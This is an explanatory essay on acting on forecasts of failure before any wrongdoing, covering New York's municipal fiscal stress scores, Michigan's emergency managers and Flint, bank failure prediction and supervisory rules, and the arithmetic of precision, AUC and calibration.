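# Acting on AI forecasts of institutional failure before any wrongdoing has occurred

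## What it means to act on a forecast of failure

Public authorities try to predict which cities will run out of money, which banks will fail and which children will come to harm, and they sometimes step in before anyone has broken a rule. They stepped in too late at Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, saw weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in its 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its own inquiry, supervisors issued no formal finding on the problem until November 2022, and the bank failed in March 2023 before they could finish lowering its rating. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that a later outside review concluded that staff "knew, or should have known" of the bank's vulnerabilities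 by March 2022.

A forecast gives the probability of an event within a stated period, such as a 20 percent chance that a bank fails within two years. An anticipatory intervention is an action that an authority takes because of a forecast, before the predicted harm and without a finding of wrongdoing. Much of bank supervision is anticipatory. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the same inquiry describes the purpose of regulation and supervision as lowering the probability of distress at banks. An authority that waits for proof of a broken rule may be able to punish but is often too late to prevent the harm. But early intervention will sometimes burden a bank, a town or a family that would have been fine if left alone, and it can be very hard to tell afterwards which ones those were.

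### Grounds for stepping in

An authority can act on a proved violation, on a dangerous practice that has not yet done harm, or on a forecast alone. Two US bank regulators carefully distinguished these grounds in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026). One is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the other is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The rule has been in force since November 2, 2026. The Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

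A proved violation has already happened. Under the rule, examiners may cite a bank for breaking a banking law, but not for a breach they expect.

To count as an "unsafe or unsound practice" under US banking law, a bank's conduct must meet two conditions. It must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits. Regulators give the example of poor underwriting, meaning loans made without proper checks on the borrower. When no harm has occurred yet, the test therefore combines a judgment about conduct with a forecast.

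Acting on a forecast alone means acting without judging the institution's conduct. Two commenters on the draft rule asked for this, and the regulators refused. They replied that without a finding of imprudence, a bank could face strict liability (liability without fault) merely for taking risks, which is a bank's business. They will train examiners that the likelihood of harm, however high, cannot by itself support a formal demand on a bank. The banking statute does let regulators act on one kind of forecast, since they may order a bank to stop a practice that they have "reasonable cause to believe" it is about to begin. But this forecast concerns misconduct rather than failure.

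Outside banking, the case for intervening often depends more on the forecast. A town whose largest employer closes may be heading for insolvency even though its council did nothing careless. A parent may get a high risk score because of old entries in public records, none of them a finding of abuse. In child welfare, someone has usually also phoned to report a concern, but an unproved allegation does not establish a violation, and a risk score adds only a probability.

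### The ladder of actions

What an authority needs to act depends on the action it intends to take. In all three fields, the actions run from mild to severe in much the same order.

| Step | City or county | Bank | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer look | State officials review budgets and audits | Extra examination | Caseworker investigates a report |
| Private warning | Letter to local officials | Supervisory observation | Advice and an offer of voluntary help |
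| Required plan | Recovery plan under state oversight | Matter requiring attention, then a cease-and-desist order | Safety plan or court-ordered services |
| Outside manager | State-appointed manager | Conservator | Court supervision of the home |
| Closure or removal | Rare: merger or dissolution | Receivership | Foster care |

In the banking column, the legal test gets stricter with each step. A supervisory observation is a suggestion, and regulators are not allowed to treat it as anything more. A matter requiring attention (MRA) is a formal demand that the bank correct a problem, short of an enforcement order. To issue one for an imprudent practice, examiners need to show that the practice "could reasonably be expected to" cause material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. The regulators describe this as a lower bar than "likely", the standard for an unsafe or unsound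 practice. A finding of such a practice can support cease-and-desist orders, some fines and the loss of deposit insurance. The regulators declined to attach a percentage or a time limit to "likely". Under the rule, a bank's failure to fix an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so examiners who want to take enforcement action must establish the grounds for it separately.

If a regulator determines that a practice is likely to make a bank insolvent before the ordinary proceedings end, it can quickly issue a temporary order that binds the bank in the meantime.

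The same response to a forecast can affect its subjects very differently. Banks live with examiners as a routine part of business, but for a family, a closer look can mean a stranger in the kitchen asking the children questions, and a report that leads nowhere may still leave a record.

### From data to a later check

Acting on a forecast involves several steps, each of which can fail separately: collecting data, computing a score, setting a threshold, taking action, changing the outcome, and later checking the result. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), by a large group of computer scientists, statisticians and social scientists, argues that research has concentrated on prediction and neglected the other steps. According to the paper, most predictive systems are tested for accuracy, but nobody is accountable for whether they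 do any good once in use.

The data are records of past cases, which include earlier decisions as well as outcomes. Harm to a child often goes unrecorded, so designers may train a model to predict something that is recorded, such as placement in foster care, which the agency itself decides. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, treat such choices as a question of validity, meaning whether a tool measures what its users think it measures. In their view, a badly framed prediction problem can undermine the case for using the tool at all.

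The model uses the data to produce a risk score, a number or grade that ranks cases by predicted risk. A score of 17 out of 20 does not necessarily correspond to a particular probability. The authority then sets a threshold, the level of predicted risk at which it acts. That choice depends on resources as well as danger, because agencies commonly use such models to ration scarce staff and money. An office with ten investigators will set a higher threshold than an office with fifty.

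Next, somebody has to act on the flag, and often nobody does. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study of job-placement services in which researchers gave a randomly chosen group of caseworkers a tool that recommended the best program for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

Where staff do act, the outcome may or may not change. Two education programs in the same review had different results. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects on students. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising program guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial has a much stronger design, but it tested the advising and the data together, so it gives no reason to think that a prediction without the advising would have done the same.

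The last step is to check the forecast against what happened, but acting on the forecast makes this harder. If a supervisor forces a weak bank to raise capital and the bank survives, the forecast of failure looks wrong in the records, even though the bank might have failed without the new capital.

### What "AI" covers

The label covers tools of very different complexity. Among the simplest is the ratio rule, in which an official divides one figure by another, such as a city's cash by its monthly spending, and compares the result with a fixed threshold. Many systems in official use are still ratio rules, even when they are marketed as something else. US law, for example, ties a series of mandatory measures to a bank's capital ratios.

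A statistical model replaces the official's fixed line with weights estimated from past cases. The commonest form, logistic regression, takes a set of measurements x₁, x₂ and so on and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where p is the probability of failure and the computer chooses a, b₁, b₂ and the rest so that the formula fits the record of which past cases failed. Anyone can read off how much each measurement counts. Machine learning gives up some of that legibility. A typical method builds hundreds of small decision trees and combines their answers, and in this way it can find that low cash matters only when debt is also rising, without anyone having told it to look. Language models, the newest tools, can read examiners' reports, council minutes or caseworkers' notes and turn them into a score or a summary.

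Liu and colleagues apply one framework across this whole range, and for most purposes that seems right, because a threshold set too low does the same damage whether the forecast came from a spreadsheet or a neural network. The differences matter more when the person affected asks for reasons, and when inputs are slow to show trouble. Financial ratios, for example, record what has already happened to a balance sheet. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance to have supervisors assess forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators.

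An agency can also act without a model. The warnings about Silicon Valley Bank came from examiners, and the 2026 rule leaves each decision to an examiner's judgment "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". Liu and colleagues borrow the phrase "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an agency would do without a model, which is usually to apply manual rules or trust its staff. That is the fair comparison for any model, since people also make errors and rarely keep track of them.

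### Why families belong beside cities and banks

A child welfare agency faces a decision with the same structure as a bank supervisor's, though a family is not an institution and comparing one to a bank can sound callous. The agency has partial records and must pick a few cases out of many, most of which would turn out all right, and a wrong choice in either direction does serious harm. Child welfare is also the best-studied of the three fields. One tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), scores families reported to child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Researchers have examined it in far more detail than bank supervisors usually allow for their confidential ratings. The agency is also an institution that can itself fail, by leaving a child in danger or by removing one who was safe.

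Bank supervision is only partly comparable to child protection, because a bank accepts supervision when it takes its charter and can hire lawyers, while a family reported by a neighbor never agreed to be supervised. A level of error that is tolerable when choosing which bank to examine may therefore be intolerable when choosing which child to remove.

### Terms for judging a forecast

Suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 banks, 20 of which will fail within two years, and the supervisor's model flags 50 banks, including 15 of the 20 that will fail. The usual measures are then as follows.

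| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often the event happens among all cases | 20 of 1,000 banks fail: 2 percent |
| False alarm | A flagged case that would not have failed | 35 flagged banks were sound |
| Miss | A failure that the model did not flag | 5 banks failed without a flag |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases in which the event happens | 15 of 50: 30 percent |
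| AUC | The chance that a random failing case ranks above a random surviving one | At 0.9, the failing bank has the higher score in nine pairs out of ten |
| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 40 banks with a forecast of 30 percent, about 12 fail |

This imaginary model is good. It catches three quarters of the failures, and a flagged bank is 15 times as likely to fail as a bank picked at random. Yet 70 percent of its flags are false alarms, because failure is rare to begin with. The arithmetic is general:

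precision = (share of failures caught × base rate) / share of cases flagged

In the example, that is 0.75 × 0.02 / 0.05, or 30 percent. The formula can also be used to identify weak tools. Liu and colleagues report an outside test of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all patients. Since it caught the other 33 percent, a patient with an alert was about 1.8 times (0.33 / 0.18) as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

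AUC (area under the curve), which vendors like to quote, measures how well a model ranks banks by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration measures whether the model's probabilities match actual failure rates. If a supervisor halved every probability from a well-calibrated model, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but banks with a stated risk of 15 percent would fail 30 percent of the time. The ranking is enough to decide which 50 banks to visit first, but a supervisor needs accurate probabilities to decide whether a particular bank's risk is high enough to justify taking it over.

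## Warnings that a city or county will run out of money

New York State scores nearly every local government outside New York City once a year for signs that it cannot cover its costs. The state comptroller, an elected official who audits local governments, launched the Fiscal Stress Monitoring System to do this in 2013. The system uses financial ratios to rank governments and label those with the worst scores, but it does not estimate the probability of failure.

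### How New York arrives at a label

New York law requires each local government to file an annual financial report, and the comptroller's staff compare the figures with fixed thresholds. The New York State Comptroller's *Fiscal Stress Monitoring System • System Basics* (2022) lists five categories of figures for counties, cities, towns and villages: fund balance (the savings left at year end), operating deficits, cash, short-term borrowing to cover bills, and fixed costs.

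The New York State Comptroller's fiscal stress score gives a government points when one of its financial figures crosses a set threshold. Since fiscal 2017, a general fund balance of zero or less has added points, according to *Fiscal Stress Monitoring System Enhancements For Counties, Cities, Towns and Villages* (2017). The same revision dropped the points for a single large deficit in the current year. This avoids penalizing a town that draws on its savings once to repair a bridge, but it delays the warning if the deficit is the start of a longer decline.

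The points add up to a score out of 100, which determines the label. CNY Signal's *Homer Is the Only Central New York Community on Both* (2026) gives the current cut-offs, which differ for school districts.

| Score | County, city, town or village | School district |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | No label | No label |
| 25 to under 45 | No label | Susceptible to fiscal stress |
| 45 to under 55 | Susceptible to fiscal stress | Moderate stress |
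| 55 to under 65 | Moderate stress | Moderate stress |
| 65 and over | Significant stress | Significant stress |

Island Park, a village on Long Island, scored exactly 65.0 for fiscal 2025 and so got the top label.

The office also computes a separate "environmental" score from conditions that local officials cannot control. For example, a place gets points if its population is shrinking, its unemployment rate is above 8 percent or more than 15 percent of its revenue comes from state and federal aid. This score does not affect the fiscal label, so a city whose main employer has just closed can go without a fiscal warning until the loss appears in its accounts.

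The comptroller publishes the scores for school districts in January, for most villages in March and for all others in September. A label does not trigger a takeover or an order. The office offers officials training, budgeting guides and a calculator that shows the score their assumptions for next year would produce.

### What the labels catch and miss

The September 2026 round produced 15 labels, five of them in the top category, according to the Post-Journal's *Comptroller* (2026), a report in a western New York newspaper. One of the five was Dunkirk, a small city on Lake Erie, and its label came late. Dunkirk was not among the 23 governments labeled a year earlier, which the legal blog NYPPL listed in *New York State's Comptroller issues fiscal stress monitoring report* (2025). By November 2025 the state comptroller's office was worried enough to send the city ten recommendations about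 its budget. The label came ten months later and described the city's 2025 accounts. In the same week, Dunkirk's own comptroller warned that the city did not have enough money to operate through the next spring, according to the Post-Journal's *Dunkirk finances ‘alarming,’ city comptroller reports* (2026).

According to the Post-Journal's *Dunkirk budget proposal termed ‘unreasonable’* (2026), state reviewers who returned in November 2026 found that the city had fully carried out three of the ten recommendations, and that its records were too unreliable for them to check important parts of the 2027 budget. The scoring system uses figures that local governments report about themselves, so a city with unreliable records also has an unreliable score.

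Some places send in no figures. For fiscal 2024, 240 municipalities filed too late for a score, nearly double the number ten years earlier. Island Park had no score from 2020 to 2023 and then entered the highest stress category. The town of Massena and the village of Washingtonville had no scores from 2018 to 2023 and were then rated in moderate stress. NYPPL's *New York State Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli releases 2025 fiscal scores* (2026) reports that in the March 2026 round, almost a fifth of the villages and cities due for a score had not filed in time, and three of them had been in stress the year before. Thomas DiNapoli, the comptroller, called a gap in filing "in itself a risk". His office could add points to a municipality's stress score for such a gap.

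It is hard to tell whether a label changes what a government does. In the September rounds, the number of labels fell from 44 in 2015, according to the New York State Comptroller's *DiNapoli* (2015) press release, to 27 in 2017 and 25 in 2019, and then to 14 in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The labels may have contributed to this drop, but the comptroller also changed the scoring in between, federal pandemic aid filled many local treasuries, and the number of municipalities that did not file in time rose from 139 for fiscal 2018 to 240 for fiscal 2024.

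Results in individual cities are mixed. Albany, the state capital, had a moderate stress label for fiscal 2023, as NY State of Politics (2024) reported. It kept that label for 2024 and moved into the top category for 2025, facing eight-figure budget gaps according to Ashley (2026), in *Comptroller's report*. Its finances did not recover despite three warnings in a row. Glen Cove, on Long Island, came off the list in 2024 after officials said they had tightened spending, but was back on it in September 2026. Ostapiuk (2026), in *City of Glen Cove is back on state's fiscal stress list*, attributes its latest shortfall to a 2026 budget that counted on $3.1 million in sales tax the city did not yet have permission to collect. The label is based on the 2025 deficit, so the scoring did not take that decision into account. A councilman expects the label to make borrowing harder, which could worsen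 the city's finances.

A better test would compare governments that scored just under 45 with those that scored just over it. The two groups should be nearly identical except for the label, so if the label affects budgets, the groups' budgets should diverge in the following years.

### Other states attach more to a warning

New York's system is milder than some others. Gordon (2018), in *Predicting Municipal Fiscal Distress*, counted 22 states that actively reviewed local finances in 2016. Only eight of them, not including New York, had both a law defining local distress and a system for identifying places heading toward it.

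Ohio and Pennsylvania have laws that let the state intervene when a city is in financial trouble. Ohio passed its law after Cleveland defaulted on bank loans in 1978. The state auditor can place a city in fiscal caution, fiscal watch or fiscal emergency, and in an emergency a commission supervises the city's finances until it has carried out a recovery plan. Most grounds for declaring an emergency are problems that have already happened, such as a missed debt payment or payroll. Under a 1987 law known as Act 47, Pennsylvania appoints a coordinator to write a recovery plan for a distressed municipality. The municipality gets help and some extra power to tax, but it can lose state money if it rejects the plan without adopting an acceptable one of its own.

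Louisiana comes closest to acting on a forecast. The legislative auditor, the attorney general and the state treasurer must first all agree that a local government needs an outside administrator. Before the state can take away control, a judge must then find it reasonably certain that the government will run short of money for current spending or miss a debt payment. New York, by contrast, publishes its warnings without a hearing, and they have no legal consequences.

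### Which event counts as failure

It is hard to decide which kind of failure to forecast for a city. A default is a missed payment on a debt. Bankruptcy is a court process under Chapter 9 of the US Bankruptcy Code, and a city can enter it only if its state allows it. A state takeover is a decision by politicians. Cities can also fail their residents without any of these, by closing fire stations or leaving pipes unrepaired while they keep paying bondholders.

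Cities in financial crisis often do not go bankrupt. Cleveland defaulted in 1978 but never went bankrupt, and New York City did not file for bankruptcy in 1975 because the state and then the federal government lent it money. A model trained on bankruptcies would treat both as cities that did not fail. Radebe, Nomlala and Matenda (2025), in *Systematic Review of Financial Distress Prediction Models for Municipalities*, reviewed 24 studies and found no consensus on how to define financial distress. They treat it as a condition that comes before failure, in which a municipality cannot meet its obligations from its regular income without outside help.

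Bankruptcy at least has a clear date, but there are too few cases. Gordon counts 666 municipal filings between 1937 and 2018, about eight a year, most of them by special taxing districts (bodies that run a single service, such as water). By comparison, corporations have filed for reorganization about 10,000 times in most years since 1985. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, so about 0.01 percent file for bankruptcy each year. Even if a model caught every bankruptcy and flagged 1 percent of governments, it would raise 900 flags for eight bankruptcies, a precision of under 1 percent.

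Holian and Joffe, whose work Gordon describes, studied the Great Depression, when many cities defaulted, and applied the patterns they found to modern cities. A simple ranking of cities by general fund balance predicted better than their model. Other researchers have counted salary cuts and postponed pension payments as signs of distress, though Gordon points out that these may equally be signs of a manager who reacts quickly.

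Gordon also found that city finances change slowly. Among 1,217 cities with at least 25,000 people, about 72 percent of those in the lowest quarter for debt relative to assets in 2009 were in the lowest quarter again in 2014. A forecaster can look skillful by predicting that next year will resemble this one, so more elaborate models should have to outperform that prediction.

### What machine learning adds

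In *Can Machine Learning Algorithms Better Help Predict Fiscal Stress in Local Governments?*, a working paper for a 2025 conference at the Brookings Institution, Chen, Zha and colleagues tested several methods of predicting whether a city or town's deficit would exceed 3 percent of its revenue. They used data on 988 New York cities and towns from 2013 to 2022. The predictors were financial, economic, demographic and housing figures from the two preceding years. They trained the models on a random 80 percent of the records and tested them on the other 20 percent.

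The best performer, extremely randomized trees, averages a large number of decision trees whose splitting points are partly random. The paper's results table gives these scores:

| Method | AUC | Precision-recall area | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.642 | 0.111 | 66.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.714 | 0.283 | 70.4% |
| Neural network | 0.846 | 0.403 | 78.8% |
| Random forest | 0.842 | 0.448 | 79.4% |
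| Extremely randomized trees | 0.865 | 0.491 | 82.5% |

The accuracy column is the least informative. About 20 percent of cases had a large deficit, so predicting "no large deficit" every time would be right about 80 percent of the time without ever warning anyone. The precision-recall area measures how well a model keeps the share of its warnings that are correct high as it catches more of the real cases. A random ranking would score about 0.2, the base rate, so the best model's 0.491 is a clear improvement on guessing.

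The logistic regression's 0.111 is worse than guessing, though, which fits badly with its AUC of 0.642. The paper's text reports an AUC of 0.714 for the logistic model, but the table lists that figure for gradient boosting. The printed formula for the deficit ratio also has its sign reversed. The draft needs correcting before anyone relies on the exact size of the gap between old and new methods.

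The random split is a bigger worry because it can put Albany's 2018 record in the training data and its 2019 record in the test data. City finances change slowly, so a flexible model can do well partly by matching Albany's records. A state would need to forecast future years, so the fair test is to train on the early years and predict the later ones. The strongest predictor was the previous year's deficit, but Chen and colleagues did not compare their models with the simple rule that a place in deficit last year will be in deficit again.

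They also predict deficits above 3 percent, which are much more common than distress. One case in five had such a deficit, while the comptroller labels around one or two governments in a hundred as distressed. Some of those deficits must be deliberate, as when a town saves for years and then spends the money on a garage.

A national study came out more evenly. Liu, Li and Yoon (2025), in *Using Machine Learning Algorithms to Improve Fiscal Distress Prediction Models*, compared six methods of predicting fiscal distress, using data on local governments in 49 states from 2015 to 2017. They scored them by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that a model catches:

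F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that catches 55 percent of cases with a precision of 55 percent has an F1 of 55 percent, and so does one that catches 88 percent with a precision of 40 percent. F1 does not count the healthy governments that a model correctly leaves alone, so a large number of them cannot inflate it as they can inflate accuracy.

Their best method, exactly balanced bagging, trains many models, each on the distressed cases and an equal number of healthy ones drawn at random, and combines their predictions by vote. Its F1 ranged from 53.11 to 55.33 percent, depending on how the researchers had thinned out the healthy cases beforehand. Logistic regression, the older method, ranged from 27 to 58 percent, so it was much worse than bagging when set up badly and slightly better when set up well. Bagging's advantage is that it works without much tuning,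 which may matter to a state office with no statistician. With either method, an F1 in the fifties means many false alarms, missed cases or both.

Italy has a legal status for municipalities that cannot pay their debts, which gives researchers there a clearer event to predict. In 2021, Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues used gradient boosting on Italian municipalities and found that geography and population were among the best predictors, along with financial ratios. *Predicting municipalities in financial distress* (2023) combined machine learning with expert judgment, using data from the Italian Court of Auditors. Its data also included few bankruptcies.

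On this evidence, flexible models probably rank cities better when the target is a fairly common deficit, and they use local economic conditions that New York leaves out of its fiscal label. For rarer and more serious trouble, their advantage over a well-built simple model is doubtful. Radebe and colleagues add that reported gains seldom last in practice unless researchers have tested the model on later periods. States seem to have been slow to adopt these methods. Chen and colleagues describe existing systems, including those of New York, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, as typically relying on thresholds and traditional statistics.

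### Michigan's emergency managers and Flint

Michigan had an early warning score too, a ten-point scale that Kloha, Weissert and Kleine published in 2005. It gave a government one point for each warning sign, such as a shrinking population or repeated deficits. But the state's strongest power, appointing an emergency manager in place of the mayor and council, did not depend on the score. The state could use this power after its officials reviewed a city's accounts and the governor declared a financial emergency.

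A 2011 Michigan law let state-appointed emergency managers set budgets, sell property and cancel union contracts. Voters repealed it in November 2012. The legislature passed a replacement the following month and included spending in it, which protected it from another referendum under the state constitution. The new law let local officials choose between an agreement with the state, a manager, mediation with creditors and bankruptcy, and it let a council remove a manager by a two-thirds vote after 18 months. Residents and local officials sued to overturn it, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2016, holding that there is no fundamental right to elect local officials and that states have wide latitude in how they organize local government.

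Flint, a former center of car manufacturing, was under state control from 2002 to 2004, and the governor imposed a manager on it again in late 2011. The city was already running deficits, so the problem was visible without a model. Four managers ran Flint in turn until April 2015, and their main job was to balance its budget.

Flint had long bought treated water from Detroit. In 2013 the elected council voted to join a new regional pipeline, which would take years to build, and the city's managers decided to use the Flint River in the meantime because it was cheaper. The city switched in April 2014 without adding chemicals to control corrosion, and state environmental officials did not require it to add them. Lead from old pipes got into the drinking water, and an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, killed at least 12 people.

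In March 2015 the council voted 7 to 1 to go back to Detroit's water. The manager refused, citing the cost. The next month the state ended the manager's term and lent Flint $7 million to clear its deficit, on the condition that the city not return to Detroit's system without state approval. Flint switched back in October 2015. A task force appointed by the governor concluded in 2016 that the managers, not elected officials, had decided to use the river, and it put most of the blame for the disaster on the state's environmental agency.

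Defenders of the law argue that the fatal error was a regulator's, and that a poor city with an elected government might have chosen the cheap water too. That is plausible for the original switch but much less so for the last seven months, when the council had voted to stop using the water and the manager had overruled it. Defenders also cite Detroit, where a manager appointed in 2013 took the city into bankruptcy that July. Detroit left bankruptcy at the end of 2014 with about $7 billion less debt.

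The state set out to prevent Flint from going bankrupt, and by that measure alone it succeeded. The city's deficit was also gone. But financial forecasts do not measure the kind of harm that occurred. The managers had authority over the water supply, but the state judged them on the budget, and residents could not vote them out.

Michigan became much more cautious afterwards. In 2018 it had no emergency manager in any city or school district for the first time since 2000. In 2020 the state agreed to pay $600 million toward a settlement with Flint's residents, far more than using river water could have saved. When Highland Park, a small city surrounded mostly by Detroit, ran up tens of millions of dollars in disputed water debts, the state could have used the 2012 law to send in a manager but did not. It brokered a settlement in 2023 and contributed its own money.

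## Forecasts of bank failure and what supervisors do with them

Bank supervisors have better data for forecasting failures than the state officials who watch city budgets. About 550 US banks failed between 2000 and 2023, and each failure has a date, the day a regulator closed the bank. Banks also file detailed accounts every quarter, and examiners visit to check them.

### What examiners' ratings forecast

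Most US banks get a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 if they are small. Examiners grade capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. They also give the bank an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5, called its CAMELS rating after the initials of those six areas. When regulators devised the system in the 1970s, they meant the worst grades to include banks that would probably fail soon, so the rating has always been partly a forecast, though it does not include a probability of failure.

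The ratings are confidential, but economists at the Federal Reserve can study them. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, matched more than 200,000 examinations with the later history of about 10,000 banks. They found that the ratings worsen sharply before a bank fails.

| Overall CAMELS rating | Share of all ratings, 2000–2023 | Share in the last year before a failure |
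|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong) | 32% | 1% |
| 2 (satisfactory) | 57% | 6% |
| 3 (less than satisfactory) | 7% | 6% |
| 4 (deficient) | 2% | 17% |
| 5 (critically deficient) | 1% | 70% |

Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never fail within the next three years. About 6 percent of banks rated 4 fail in that time, as do about 30 percent of those rated 5, the worst grade. Most of the banks rated 5 therefore survive, and some may do so because the rating led supervisors to make them fix their problems in time.

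Supervisors examine banks with bad ratings more closely. The average gap between examinations is 415 days for all banks but 177 days for banks in their final year, when examinations also last about three weeks longer. Federal rather than state agencies lead 87 percent of examinations in that final year, compared with 60 percent overall.

### Models built on quarterly accounts

A statistical model can make the same forecast from the quarterly accounts alone. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Failing Banks*, followed most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that failing banks typically have rising losses, shrinking capital and a growing dependence on expensive funding, such as fixed-term deposits with high interest rates. A few public accounting figures are enough to predict most failures.

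In their study of supervision, the three economists compared such models with the CAMELS ratings. The accounting figures were the bank's income relative to its assets, its reliance on expensive funding, and its lending growth over the previous three years. Every model also included the bank's age. The table gives each model's AUC on data not used to fit it.

| Predictors | Failure within 1 year | 2 to 3 years ahead | 4 to 5 years ahead |
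|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS rating | 0.960 | 0.762 | 0.656 |
| Income and funding | 0.933 | 0.808 | 0.723 |
| Loan growth | 0.722 | 0.671 | 0.738 |
| Income, funding and loan growth | 0.936 | 0.832 | 0.778 |
| All of the above | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.790 |

Examiners predict bank failure slightly better than a simple model one year ahead. Beyond that, the model does better, despite having no access to the bank's managers or loan files. Four to five years ahead, even loan growth alone predicts failure better than the examiners' rating.

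Fast lending growth is a warning sign because a bank often achieves it by accepting worse borrowers, whose defaults come years later. Examiners gave this little weight from 2000 to 2007, when credit grew very fast but the share of banks with a rating of 3 or worse stayed historically low. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may overlook such risks, as investors do, or may see them but hold back because restraining a profitable, growing bank that turns out to be sound does economic and political damage.

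The one-year score of 0.960 partly reflects supervisors' knowledge of their own plans, because they rate a bank 5 and then decide when to close it. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 fell on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers for closures.

Even an accurate forecast flags mostly sound banks, because few banks fail. About 0.29 percent fail within a year, or 29 in every 10,000. A cutoff based on CAMELS can catch about 75 percent of failures while flagging just under 1 percent of sound banks. Among 10,000 banks, it would flag about 22 that fail and up to 100 that don't, so about 18 percent of its flags would be correct. Catching close to 90 percent of failures means flagging about 5 percent of sound banks, and then only about 5 percent of flags are correct.

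Combining the ratings with the accounts improves forecasts more than the difference in AUC would imply. At a cutoff strict enough to catch only the most obvious tenth of failures, 28 percent of the flags from ratings alone are correct, compared with 50 percent of those from the combined model. AUC barely reflects this improvement because it averages over all possible cutoffs, including many that no supervisor would use.

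The accounting model's flags are much less accurate four to five years ahead. Even at that strict cutoff, only about 2 percent of the banks it flags fail in that period. This is roughly four times the base rate, so the model has some predictive value, and supervisors could reasonably use it to choose which banks get an extra visit. But its AUC of 0.778 does not show how few of its flags are correct.

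### Cassandra and the news

Banks write their own quarterly accounts, which arrive late. Staff at the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, have tried to get around both problems by using only financial news. Their system, Cassandra, estimates the probability that a bank will be in distress within two months. *Predicting bank's distress using AI and NLP on financial news* (Kouris, Arranz Barquero and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a proof of concept.

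The system starts from more than 15 million news items published since 2007. Software picks out the names of banks, countries and central banks and discards irrelevant stories, such as those about a bank's analysts raising a price target for another company. It also uses a language model to spot duplicates, so that one event covered by three agencies counts once. About 316,000 items remain. A set of 28 programs then rates each headline from −1 (very bad news) to +1 (very good). Some add up values for words in a dictionary, some are large language models following a written instruction, and others are neural networks the team trained on regulatory news it had labeled by hand.

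The specialized training matters because general programs can misclassify banking news. One test headline reported that a Greek bank's non-performing exposures (loans that borrowers have stopped repaying) had fallen by €3.7 billion. This was good news for the bank, but the general programs treated "fell" as bad news. The team's own networks classified the headline correctly.

Cassandra then turns the scores into more than 500 measures, such as a 90-day moving average of a bank's news scores. An algorithm keeps the 200 or so most useful, and a machine-learning model uses them to estimate the probability of distress. The team tested the model on a later period than its training data, which the New York study of city deficits did not do, and reports a hit rate above 80 percent.

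A supervisor needs to know a tool's false alarm rate as well as its hit rate to judge how far to trust a flag. The sample had 191 banks and 94 distress events from 2015 to 2022, so a bank had a distress event in roughly 1 percent of two-month periods on average. If Cassandra caught 80 percent of the events and also flagged 10 percent of the quiet periods, about 8 in every 100 flags would be correct. The 10 percent is only an illustration, but when distress is this rare, the tool's usefulness depends on its false alarm rate.

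Cassandra's training data also includes artificial distress cases, added so that distressed and healthy banks appear in equal numbers. This is a common remedy when failures are rare, but it makes a model's raw probabilities too high unless someone corrects them. Without that correction, Cassandra's output is safer to read as a risk score than as a probability. "Distress" includes mergers and capital injections as well as bankruptcies and bailouts, so some of the events Cassandra predicts may be ordinary business decisions.

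Kouris and colleagues show Cassandra's failure probability for Silicon Valley Bank jumping in particular months and report that the models capture its collapse in March 2023. Two months' warning would be useful for arranging a sale or checking that a bank can borrow in an emergency, but it is too short to change the bank's investments.

### Prompt corrective action

US law leaves supervisors less discretion once a bank's capital falls far enough. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. In the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent savings banks stay open, and the eventual cost grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of steps that regulators must take as capital drops. The steps below are simplified and leave out the extra ratios that weight assets by risk.

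| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to under 5% | Limits on deposits that the bank gets through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 3% | Regulators must impose more, such as a sale of new shares or a cap on deposit rates |
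| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | Regulators must normally put the bank in the hands of a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

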